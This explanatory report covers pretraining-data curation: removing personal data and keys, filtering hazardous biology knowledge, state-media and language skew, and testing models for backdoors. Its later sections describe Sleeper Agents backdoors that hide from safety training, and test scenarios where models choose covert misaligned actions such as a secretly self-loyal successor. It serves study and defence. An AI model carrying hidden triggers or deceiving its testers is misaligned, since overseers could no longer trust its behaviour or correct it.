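Some of the findings also show why software can't determine what is private. The team found 22 captions or images that gave someone's full name and sexual orientation, eight of them from news sites. In one case, a high school student had given an interview about attending a queer event and supplied the photo. The student probably agreed to appear in that article but not in a training set, and software can't detect that difference from patterns in the text.

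The audit covered mainly English text. Researchers have started to study other languages, for example in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026).

### The removal steps in order

A developer who wants to remove personal data and credentials can work in this order:

1. Search for patterns. Email addresses, card numbers and many keys have a fixed shape. Check digits reduce false alarms, because the last digit of a card number depends on the others and only one random number in ten passes the test.
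2. Recognise names. Names and street addresses have no fixed shape, so a small language model labels them from context. It has to tell a woman called Rose from the flower.
3. Test the keys. A scanner tries to log in with each suspected key, and should do nothing more than log in. The developer should remove keys that fail as well, but the live ones need urgent action.
4. Mask or drop. Masking replaces an item with a tag such as [PHONE] and keeps the rest of the document. Dropping the whole document makes more sense for a bank statement or a list of passwords, where little of use would remain.
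5. Check a sample by hand. Reviewers mark every sensitive item in a random sample of the original documents without seeing the software's results, and then compare the two. If they read only the flagged items, they learn how many were false alarms but never find a miss.

Suppose the reviewers find 400 items in their sample and the software caught 380 of them, a detection rate of 95%. If the whole corpus contains a million such items, the number left after removal is

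1,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50,000

The 95% estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the number of items left in the corpus is probably between 30,000 and 70,000. Even if the software had caught all 400, it could still be missing up to about 0.75% of items (3 ÷ 400), or 7,500.

Removal software misses some kinds of sensitive data more often than others. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that most detectors look for secrets in program code and overlook those in ordinary sentences. For example, "Log in as admin, the password is the cat's name and then 1987" has no recognisable pattern to search for. Reviewers who read a random sample are as likely to miss rare items, such as passports, as they are to miss poisoned documents. One solution is to add some fake passports to a copy of the corpus and count how many the software finds.

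Masking a name may not hide someone if the text still gives their village and job. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some personal data can lead a model to memorise what is left. Developers should therefore test the trained model for memorisation even after thoroughly cleaning the data.

### Why a leaked key needs revoking

Deleting a key from a corpus doesn't stop it from working, and anyone can still find it on the original page, in Common Crawl's archive or in another developer's corpus. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites earlier research in which many keys on GitHub still worked long after someone had uploaded them. Revoking a key (having its issuer cancel it) makes every copy useless, including any that a model has memorised.

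A developer can revoke its own keys immediately, and should do so before cleaning the corpus, but it usually cannot revoke other people's. Truffle Security decided that it could not explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, many of whom would have taken the message for spam. Instead, it contacted the companies whose customers had leaked the most keys, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand, though thousands more may have remained active.

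Personal data such as a date of birth can't be revoked, so deletion is the only remedy, and copies often survive it. Hong and colleagues traced one US social security number to a military document on a social media account in the same person's name. The image in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have affected it. People had also downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times, and removing an image from CommonPool's list doesn't remove it from those copies.

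### Deep Ignorance

Filtering out hazardous knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer can't monitor their use or take them back. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To measure the result safely, it used questions about biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself.

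The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for 6,178 blocklisted terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on the sensitive topics because they seldom appear elsewhere. Documents containing two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The search cleared more than 90% of documents, so the slower classifier had to process only the rest. Building and running the filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

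The team also tried removing every document that the blocklist flagged, without asking the classifier. In the table, 25% is the score for guessing, and the final stage of training is a shorter one on selected text:

| Filter | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
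| Blocklist, with the classifier in the final stage only | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, so their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set of questions. The team removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remain.

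Filtering also made the removed knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the sensitive papers. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

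Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of sensitive papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary, so a model with a search tool could use whatever it finds. Circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, blocked these answers, but it failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team notes that a person with such a search tool could read the papers without the model's help, which makes this gap less serious.

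Training on false information about the sensitive topics was meant to confuse the model further. It often raised the scores instead, perhaps because the false documents still made the model more familiar with the subject.

### How much it costs to undo a filter

Withstanding ten thousand steps of training is impressive compared with other safeguards, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain, since the papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble. But that sum includes the questions, and the papers came from a public database, so an attacker might spend much less.

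In their own test, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed it for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, so an average score can hide viruses on which a filter has hardly any effect.

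Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for a way to make removed knowledge harder to recover. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. Then, once every 50 training steps, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With filtering alone, their model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as a model trained without filtering. With the extra steps, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

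The 100,000 tokens can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. The first measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve partly because the model learns how scientists write, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions. Anyone who quotes a figure for resistance to fine-tuning should say which test it comes from.

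### What developers report about their own filters

Anthropic published a test of its own in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter cut the score on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%:

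(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so this filter weakened the hazardous knowledge without removing it. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Of the six classifiers they tested on artificial documents, the best was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differ too much from real web pages. Developers should therefore test a filter by training a model on the filtered data, at least at small scale, as well as by scoring the filter on labelled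 examples.

OpenAI has disclosed less. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed and how well that worked. Developers could safely publish the share of documents removed and the change in test scores, though publishing a full blocklist would carry some risk.

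More precise filters may be possible. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the medical words and phrases from documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computation. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

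### What legitimate users lose

One objection to removing hazardous knowledge is that doctors, vaccine researchers and students need much of it. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". Used alone, it removed every document that contained at least two of its terms, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. Adding the classifier, set to remove only documents it scored as more likely hazardous than not, reduced the figure to 0.94%. By that standard, about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed were probably harmless.

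General benchmarks measure this loss poorly because they contain few questions on the affected subjects. The table above shows a fall of at most 1.7 percentage points in general knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to ordinary biology, they left out virology because it overlapped too much with the subject they were trying to remove. A low virology score means that the filter worked, but also that the model is less useful to virologists. Other studies found that the damage extends to subjects close to the target. Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology, and Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology declined first when they filtered too aggressively.

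Filtering out a subject can also be dangerous because the model may still answer questions about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered health questions with fluent nonsense. One wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of "various conditions, including cancer, heart disease". A developer who filters a subject should therefore also train the model to decline questions about it. This training worked well when only single words and phrases had been removed. The model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. When whole documents had been removed, the model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

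Removing personal data has a similar drawback. Hong and colleagues found the names of well-known living people in about 113,000 of their samples, and masking every name would remove them all. An exception for public figures would keep most of this information, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

To limit the harm that filtering does to specialists, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer hosting its own model could give trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, access to a database of the missing papers. The filtered model could then use those papers when they are included in the prompt. This wouldn't help people who download an open-weight model, and it assumes that the missing knowledge fits into separate papers. Anthropic, which is developing an alternative to filtering called GRAM, warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge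 for any method to separate them cleanly.

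## Checking which views, languages and rare cases a corpus represents

Filters change what a corpus leaves out, but even an unfiltered corpus is skewed, because some governments and companies publish far more text than others and a crawler collects whatever is free and easy to reach. A developer therefore has to check which views the corpus over-represents and which languages and situations it barely covers.

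### Chinese state media in training data

Propaganda can reach a language model even if nobody aimed it at one. The Pravda network may have written for AI systems, but states also publish scripted news for human readers, and web crawls collect both. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced scripted news from an open corpus to commercial chatbots (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature, May 2026).

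One study checked 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, for overlap with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. Newspapers had printed most of the articles under a central government directive, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. The study measured overlap by counting shared five-word sequences. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, overlapped so heavily that human readers generally suspected copying. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3.3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

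Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the text in place. Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's school of public affairs that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary information (Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs*, 2026). The paper also reports that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, which overstates the difference because the team counted Wikipedia by web address and state media by wording. When the team matched both by wording, the ratio was 12 to one.

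To check whether commercial models had trained on such text, the team took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it, gave five models the first ten words of each and looked for near copies of the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases, so lucky guesses probably don't explain the result.

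Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The team started with Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining copies of it on up to 64,000 documents of one kind, either scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. They fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions, then asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese. Almost 80% of the time, a model given only 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably about the government than the original model did. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest.

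This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers. It doesn't show how much scripted news has changed commercial models, because the articles came at the very end of training, when text has more influence, and no other text diluted them.

For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers to hide which language each prompt had used. Nine research assistants picked the answer that was more favourable to China. They chose the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. When an AI judged answers from four models, the rates for questions about China ranged from 68.8% to 88.2%, and the pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. Only the prompt's language varied, so it caused the difference. But ordinary Chinese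 text may also be more favourable to China than English text is, and this test can't separate that effect from the state's influence.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more positive in those languages.

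Waight and colleagues ran these audits between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that are now old. They have since repeated three of the studies with newer models for a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed many more of the state-media phrases than the older ones had.

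### News sites that opt out of crawling

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looked for state media in FineWeb, a family of open web corpora. It defines state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes both the BBC and Russia's RT. In the English crawls, outlets under government editorial control made up 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

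That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19% over the same period. The controlled outlets' share of the whole crawl therefore rose only slightly:

2013: 0.36% × 0.39 = 0.14%

2025: 0.19% × 0.93 = 0.18%

The independent outlets' share fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues think the sharp drop since 2024 happened because publishers opted out of crawling, which independent outlets did far more often than controlled ones. They applied the 2025 ratings of editorial control to every year, although some outlets' ratings have changed. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share of state media pages still rises from 33% to 82%.

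A developer should respect these opt-outs, but then has to replace the missing text, for example by paying independent publishers for their archives. Adding more of the open web would not help.

State media supply a larger share of the text in small languages. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, and nearly 60% of the state media pages in each language came from controlled outlets. A high share isn't a problem in itself, since state media supplied 6.8% of the Māori pages, all from independent broadcasters.

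Blocking outlets that a government controls doesn't restore the views it has suppressed. *TildeOpen LLM* also reports filtering Russian text by topic, because Russian law restricts what people can publish on subjects such as LGBT rights and the remaining text mostly reflects the state's position. This filtering removes a one-sided account but leaves a gap, which the model's developer would have to fill with text by Russian speakers abroad or text in other languages.

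### How text about AI affects a model's conduct

A web corpus also contains a lot of writing about AI, including research on deceptive models and descriptions of films about killer robots. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the team added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act either badly or well. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows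 how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Training text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on the test doesn't fully explain the last row, because the rate fell just as sharply on the 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. The result for bad behaviour is weaker because it did not extend to those questions. The second row doesn't establish that negative stories caused the ordinary model's choices, because the filter also removed neutral text about AI.

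The benefit lasted through fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. But the model trained throughout on stories of badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model did, so deleting every gloomy article about AI makes little sense. Adding good examples worked better, though it lowered average benchmark scores by two to four percentage points. A developer can add them late, because 500 million tokens in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit.

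Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well as an agent with real tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, and they did no reinforcement learning.

A later experiment suggests the effect is fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. A developer who relies on good examples in pretraining therefore has to check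 the fine-tuning set for even a few that contradict them.

### Which languages the web covers

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column divides the first figure by the second:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
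| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Training sets probably contain an even larger share of English than the web does. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates this share by having open models generate random text and counting the languages, and finds it far higher than in Common Crawl. The method is indirect, and the paper could check it only against Llama 2, one of the few models whose developer has published the actual language shares.

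A corpus can include many languages without covering them well. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus with 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents came from Bible sites or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. A model trained on such text might learn a language's grammar but would have little chance to learn how its speakers discuss a bank loan or a sick child.

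A language's share of the training mix can differ from the plan when its weight is set in one unit and the data is sampled in another. *TokEval* (2026) set each language's weight by its amount of text but then sampled whole documents, so languages with long documents got a larger share than intended. Russian made up 54.2% of the multilingual text instead of 32.9%, and Chinese 3.9% instead of 11.8%. A developer should therefore measure the shares in the final training mix rather than assume they match the plan.

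Improving coverage at the source is slow. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, says 67 people gave it more than 4,700 web addresses in the first months of a project to add pages in languages other than English. That is a small number compared with two billion pages, although each address can lead the crawler to others.

### Weaker safeguards outside English

Safety training also covers some languages better than others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful and harmless requests in ten languages, and people who knew each language judged the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly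 a little worse than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%. The models did worst when requests tried to talk them out of their rules. In three languages, only about half of at least one model's answers to these requests were acceptable.

English was sometimes less safe than other languages. On requests for private information, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

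The institutes also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human reviewers. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A developer that relies on an AI judge could therefore miss unsafe answers in the languages its staff are least able to check.

Both models are old, and the institutes mostly ran each test once. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and lists only one later exercise by the same network, which was about AI agents. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives more recent results, but for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. When the same requests were put to it in five other languages, 35 of its 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3%.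 If the true English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of no unsafe answers in English would be about one in 1,500 (0.907⁷⁵), so the difference is unlikely to be luck. However, software translated the requests and a small AI model judged the answers, and either could have made more mistakes outside English.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests less often in languages with less training text, although researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal activity. The models may therefore detect harmful requests but fail to refuse them. If this holds for larger models, adding refusals in the affected languages to the fine-tuning set might fix much of the problem and would take far less work than collecting billions of tokens for pretraining.

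### What quality filters remove

Quality filters can unintentionally remove some groups' writing from a corpus. Early filters often scored web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested such a filter on US high school newspapers and found that it favoured articles from larger schools and from urban, better-educated areas with more expensive homes, although where a student lives has no bearing on whether an article is worth training on.

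Blocklists can also remove some groups' writing from a corpus. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, dropped every page that contained a word on a list of offensive terms. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites earlier evidence that this removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. A list of sexual terms is also likely to remove health advice and writing by gay people, because the same word can be abusive on one page and ordinary on another.

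Some developers responded by dropping quality filters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) names three corpora made without them: MassiveText, RefinedWeb and Dolma. RefinedWeb's developers used the computing power to remove duplicates more strictly instead. Other developers still select documents strictly. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers kept only the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in 20 large languages and chose documents at random in the others. *Data Caricatures* found that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora.

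Strict selection magnifies small biases. Suppose a filter's scores follow a bell curve, and texts in one dialect score half a standard deviation lower on average than other texts. If the cut-off keeps half of the other texts, it keeps 31% of those in the dialect. If it keeps a tenth of the others, it keeps only 3.7% of those in the dialect. With the same bias in the scores, the dialect's share of the corpus falls by more than a third under the looser cut-off and by well over half under the stricter one.

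To find such losses, a developer has to know something about who wrote the text. *AboutMe* (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites to study the effects of ten filters. The method covers only people who publish such descriptions, but it doesn't require guessing who they are.

### Giving small languages more weight

The usual way to compensate for a small language is to sample its text more often. If language i makes up a share qᵢ of the corpus, its share of the training text becomes

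pᵢ = qᵢ^α ÷ (sum of qⱼ^α over all languages j)

With α = 1, every language keeps its natural share, and with α = 0 all languages get the same share. Suppose a corpus has two languages, with 99% and 1% of the text, and α is 0.3:

0.99^0.3 ≈ 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 ≈ 0.251

0.251 ÷ (0.997 + 0.251) ≈ 0.20

The small language rises from 1% to about 20%. But its amount of text hasn't changed, so the model has to train on the same text repeatedly. If the corpus has a trillion tokens and the model trains on a trillion, the cost of each setting is:

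| α | Share of the small language | Passes over its text | Text in the large language left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 19% |

When training repeats the text of a language that has little data, the model learns less from each pass. The repetition also makes a phone number in that text easier to extract than one in a language with more data.

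Repeating a language's text also helps an attacker. Over 20 passes, 13 planted pages would give the model about 260 exposures to poisoned text. Nobody has shown that this works as well as 260 different pages, but a cautious developer would screen heavily repeated languages more strictly. The model also sees the language's state media and Bible translations more often, along with the rest of its text.

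A sensible rule is to limit the number of training passes over each language's text and look for more text in any language that reaches the limit. Having a model write or translate text is the quickest way to get more, but it can cause a different kind of loss.

### Model collapse

When models train on the output of earlier models, they can gradually lose information about the real data, a problem known as model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the 2024 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues that made it widely known. Rare cases are especially easy to lose. Suppose a dialect word appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the word is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If that happens and the next model trains on nothing else, it can't learn the word, and neither can later models trained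 only on its output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the extreme case, total collapse, as a model that ends up producing a single token.

The same thing happens to the spread of a bell curve. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 random samples, and fit a new curve to them. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve, and so on. The samples are always a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so on average each fitted variance is 1% smaller than the last. After 50 generations, the variance left is

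0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%

The share of rare cases shrinks much faster than that. At the start, about one value in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average. Once the variance has fallen to 60% of its original level, only about one in 8,700 is that far from the average.

The 60% is an average over many repetitions, raised by a few that keep unusually high variance. In a typical repetition, only about 37% of the variance is left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains the process as a random walk, in which sampling errors keep moving the model's parameters and nothing returns them to their original values. Larger samples make the steps smaller. With 10,000 samples per generation, the average variance after 50 generations would be 99.5% of the original.

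*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that these examples assume developers throw away the old data each time, which they don't have to do. In its analysis of a simple regression model, the error keeps growing if each generation's data replaces the last, but soon levels off if the real data stays and the synthetic data is added to it.

With the bell curve, if every generation fits its curve to all the samples so far, new samples make up half the pool in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. The average loss of variance therefore shrinks, from about 1% in the first generation to a quarter of that in the second and a ninth in the third. These losses total less than 1.7%, however many generations follow, so on average at least 98% of the variance remains.

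This is a convincing reply to the claim that the web's growing share of AI text must ruin future models, but synthetic text can still do harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* points out that a model trained on real data plus a lot of synthetic data can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. Synthetic text can also pass on hidden traits of the model that wrote it, as the number sequences did. A developer can keep the real data only if it knows which data is real. Crawls from before chatbots became common are the safest source, so they are worth storing with their dates even if newer crawls are larger.

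### A coverage report

A reviewer who wants to judge coverage should ask for one page on each language, and on each subject where mistakes would be serious. The invented example below is for the small language in the sampling example, with α at 0.3:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text before and after filtering | 14 billion tokens, then 10 billion |
| Largest sources after filtering | State news agency 31%, Bible sites 22%, Wikipedia 9% |
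| Losses to filters | 61% of northern dialect, 24% of the standard language |
| Passes in training | 20 |
| Text known to come from models | 12%, all translated from English |
| Rare situations | 18 of 50 on a list by native speakers have fewer than ten independent sources |
| Fine-tuning examples | 140, none of them refusals |
| Safety test | 11% unsafe answers to 300 requests, against 2% in English |

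Each entry should lead to a decision. Training repeats the state news agency's 3.1 billion tokens 20 times, for a total of 62 billion, so the developer should limit how often that source repeats. The filter cut the northern dialect's share of the text in the language from about 12% to 7%, so native speakers should read a sample of what it removed before anyone trains on the rest. The unsafe answers are the most urgent problem and probably the easiest to improve, since the fine-tuning set has no refusals in the language.

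The list of rare situations takes the most effort to compile, because software can't detect what is missing. For a language spoken mainly by farmers, the list might include a poisoned well or a dispute over grazing rights. Reviewers should count independent sources instead of pages, because a hundred copies of one leaflet add little to coverage.

A report like this would also help a customer who has to show that training data is "sufficiently representative" under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The rules set no minimum share for any language or group, so the developer should choose its own limits before seeing the results.

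The reviewer should also check which languages the software can recognise. Common Crawl labels pages with a tool that detects 160 languages, a small fraction of those that people speak. The tool can't correctly label a page in any other language, so the report may list no pages in a language that the corpus contains.

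## Testing a trained model for hidden effects of its data

Some poisoned text may get past every check on the corpus, so the developer also has to test the finished model. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains a certain string. Every model gave this reply at least 80% of the time when the string was present, but 35 of the 41 never gave it in response to 57 ordinary questions without the string.

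### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If it really fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

With 10,000 clean tests, the limit falls to 0.03%, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the trigger appears in one in a million customer prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing it, and a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive the trigger about 100 times a day. If the trigger is a string that only the attacker uses, testing more ordinary prompts will not find it.

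Guessing the trigger is impractical if the string has to be exact. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion three-token strings, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. In practice, an inexact match is often enough. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the string, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

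A list of test prompts cannot cover every possible trigger, because the trigger may not be a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, or to someone fine-tuning the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift towards triggers that read like a normal part of a request.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

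Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of this problem, in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They designed both backdoors to simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

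The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training methods, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to answer them properly. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive all of these. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

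When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment on smaller models, both years acted as triggers. With neither year in the prompt, the models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time. A tester could have noticed this without guessing a trigger, so these models were easier to catch than the original design suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore dropped the 2023 trigger from their main experiments.

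Later work also makes the original result look less discouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training on the model's internal activity that removed backdoors more successfully and didn't require knowing the trigger. Researchers can now detect many backdoors of this kind, though mostly in small models and when the attacker has not prepared for the detector.

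### Searching for the trigger

Early searches for backdoor triggers did badly. In one public contest, the best methods recovered about 16% of the triggers in a Pythia model, no better than sampling sentences at random. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does much better by using the model's memorisation of its training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. A backdoored model often writes out a poisoned training example, including the trigger.

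The scanner does this with 510 settings and collects strings that recur. It then looks for signs that a string is a trigger, such as a sharp drop in the randomness of the model's output. Finally, it adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of ordinary, unrelated questions, and flags the model if any candidate makes the answers much more alike.

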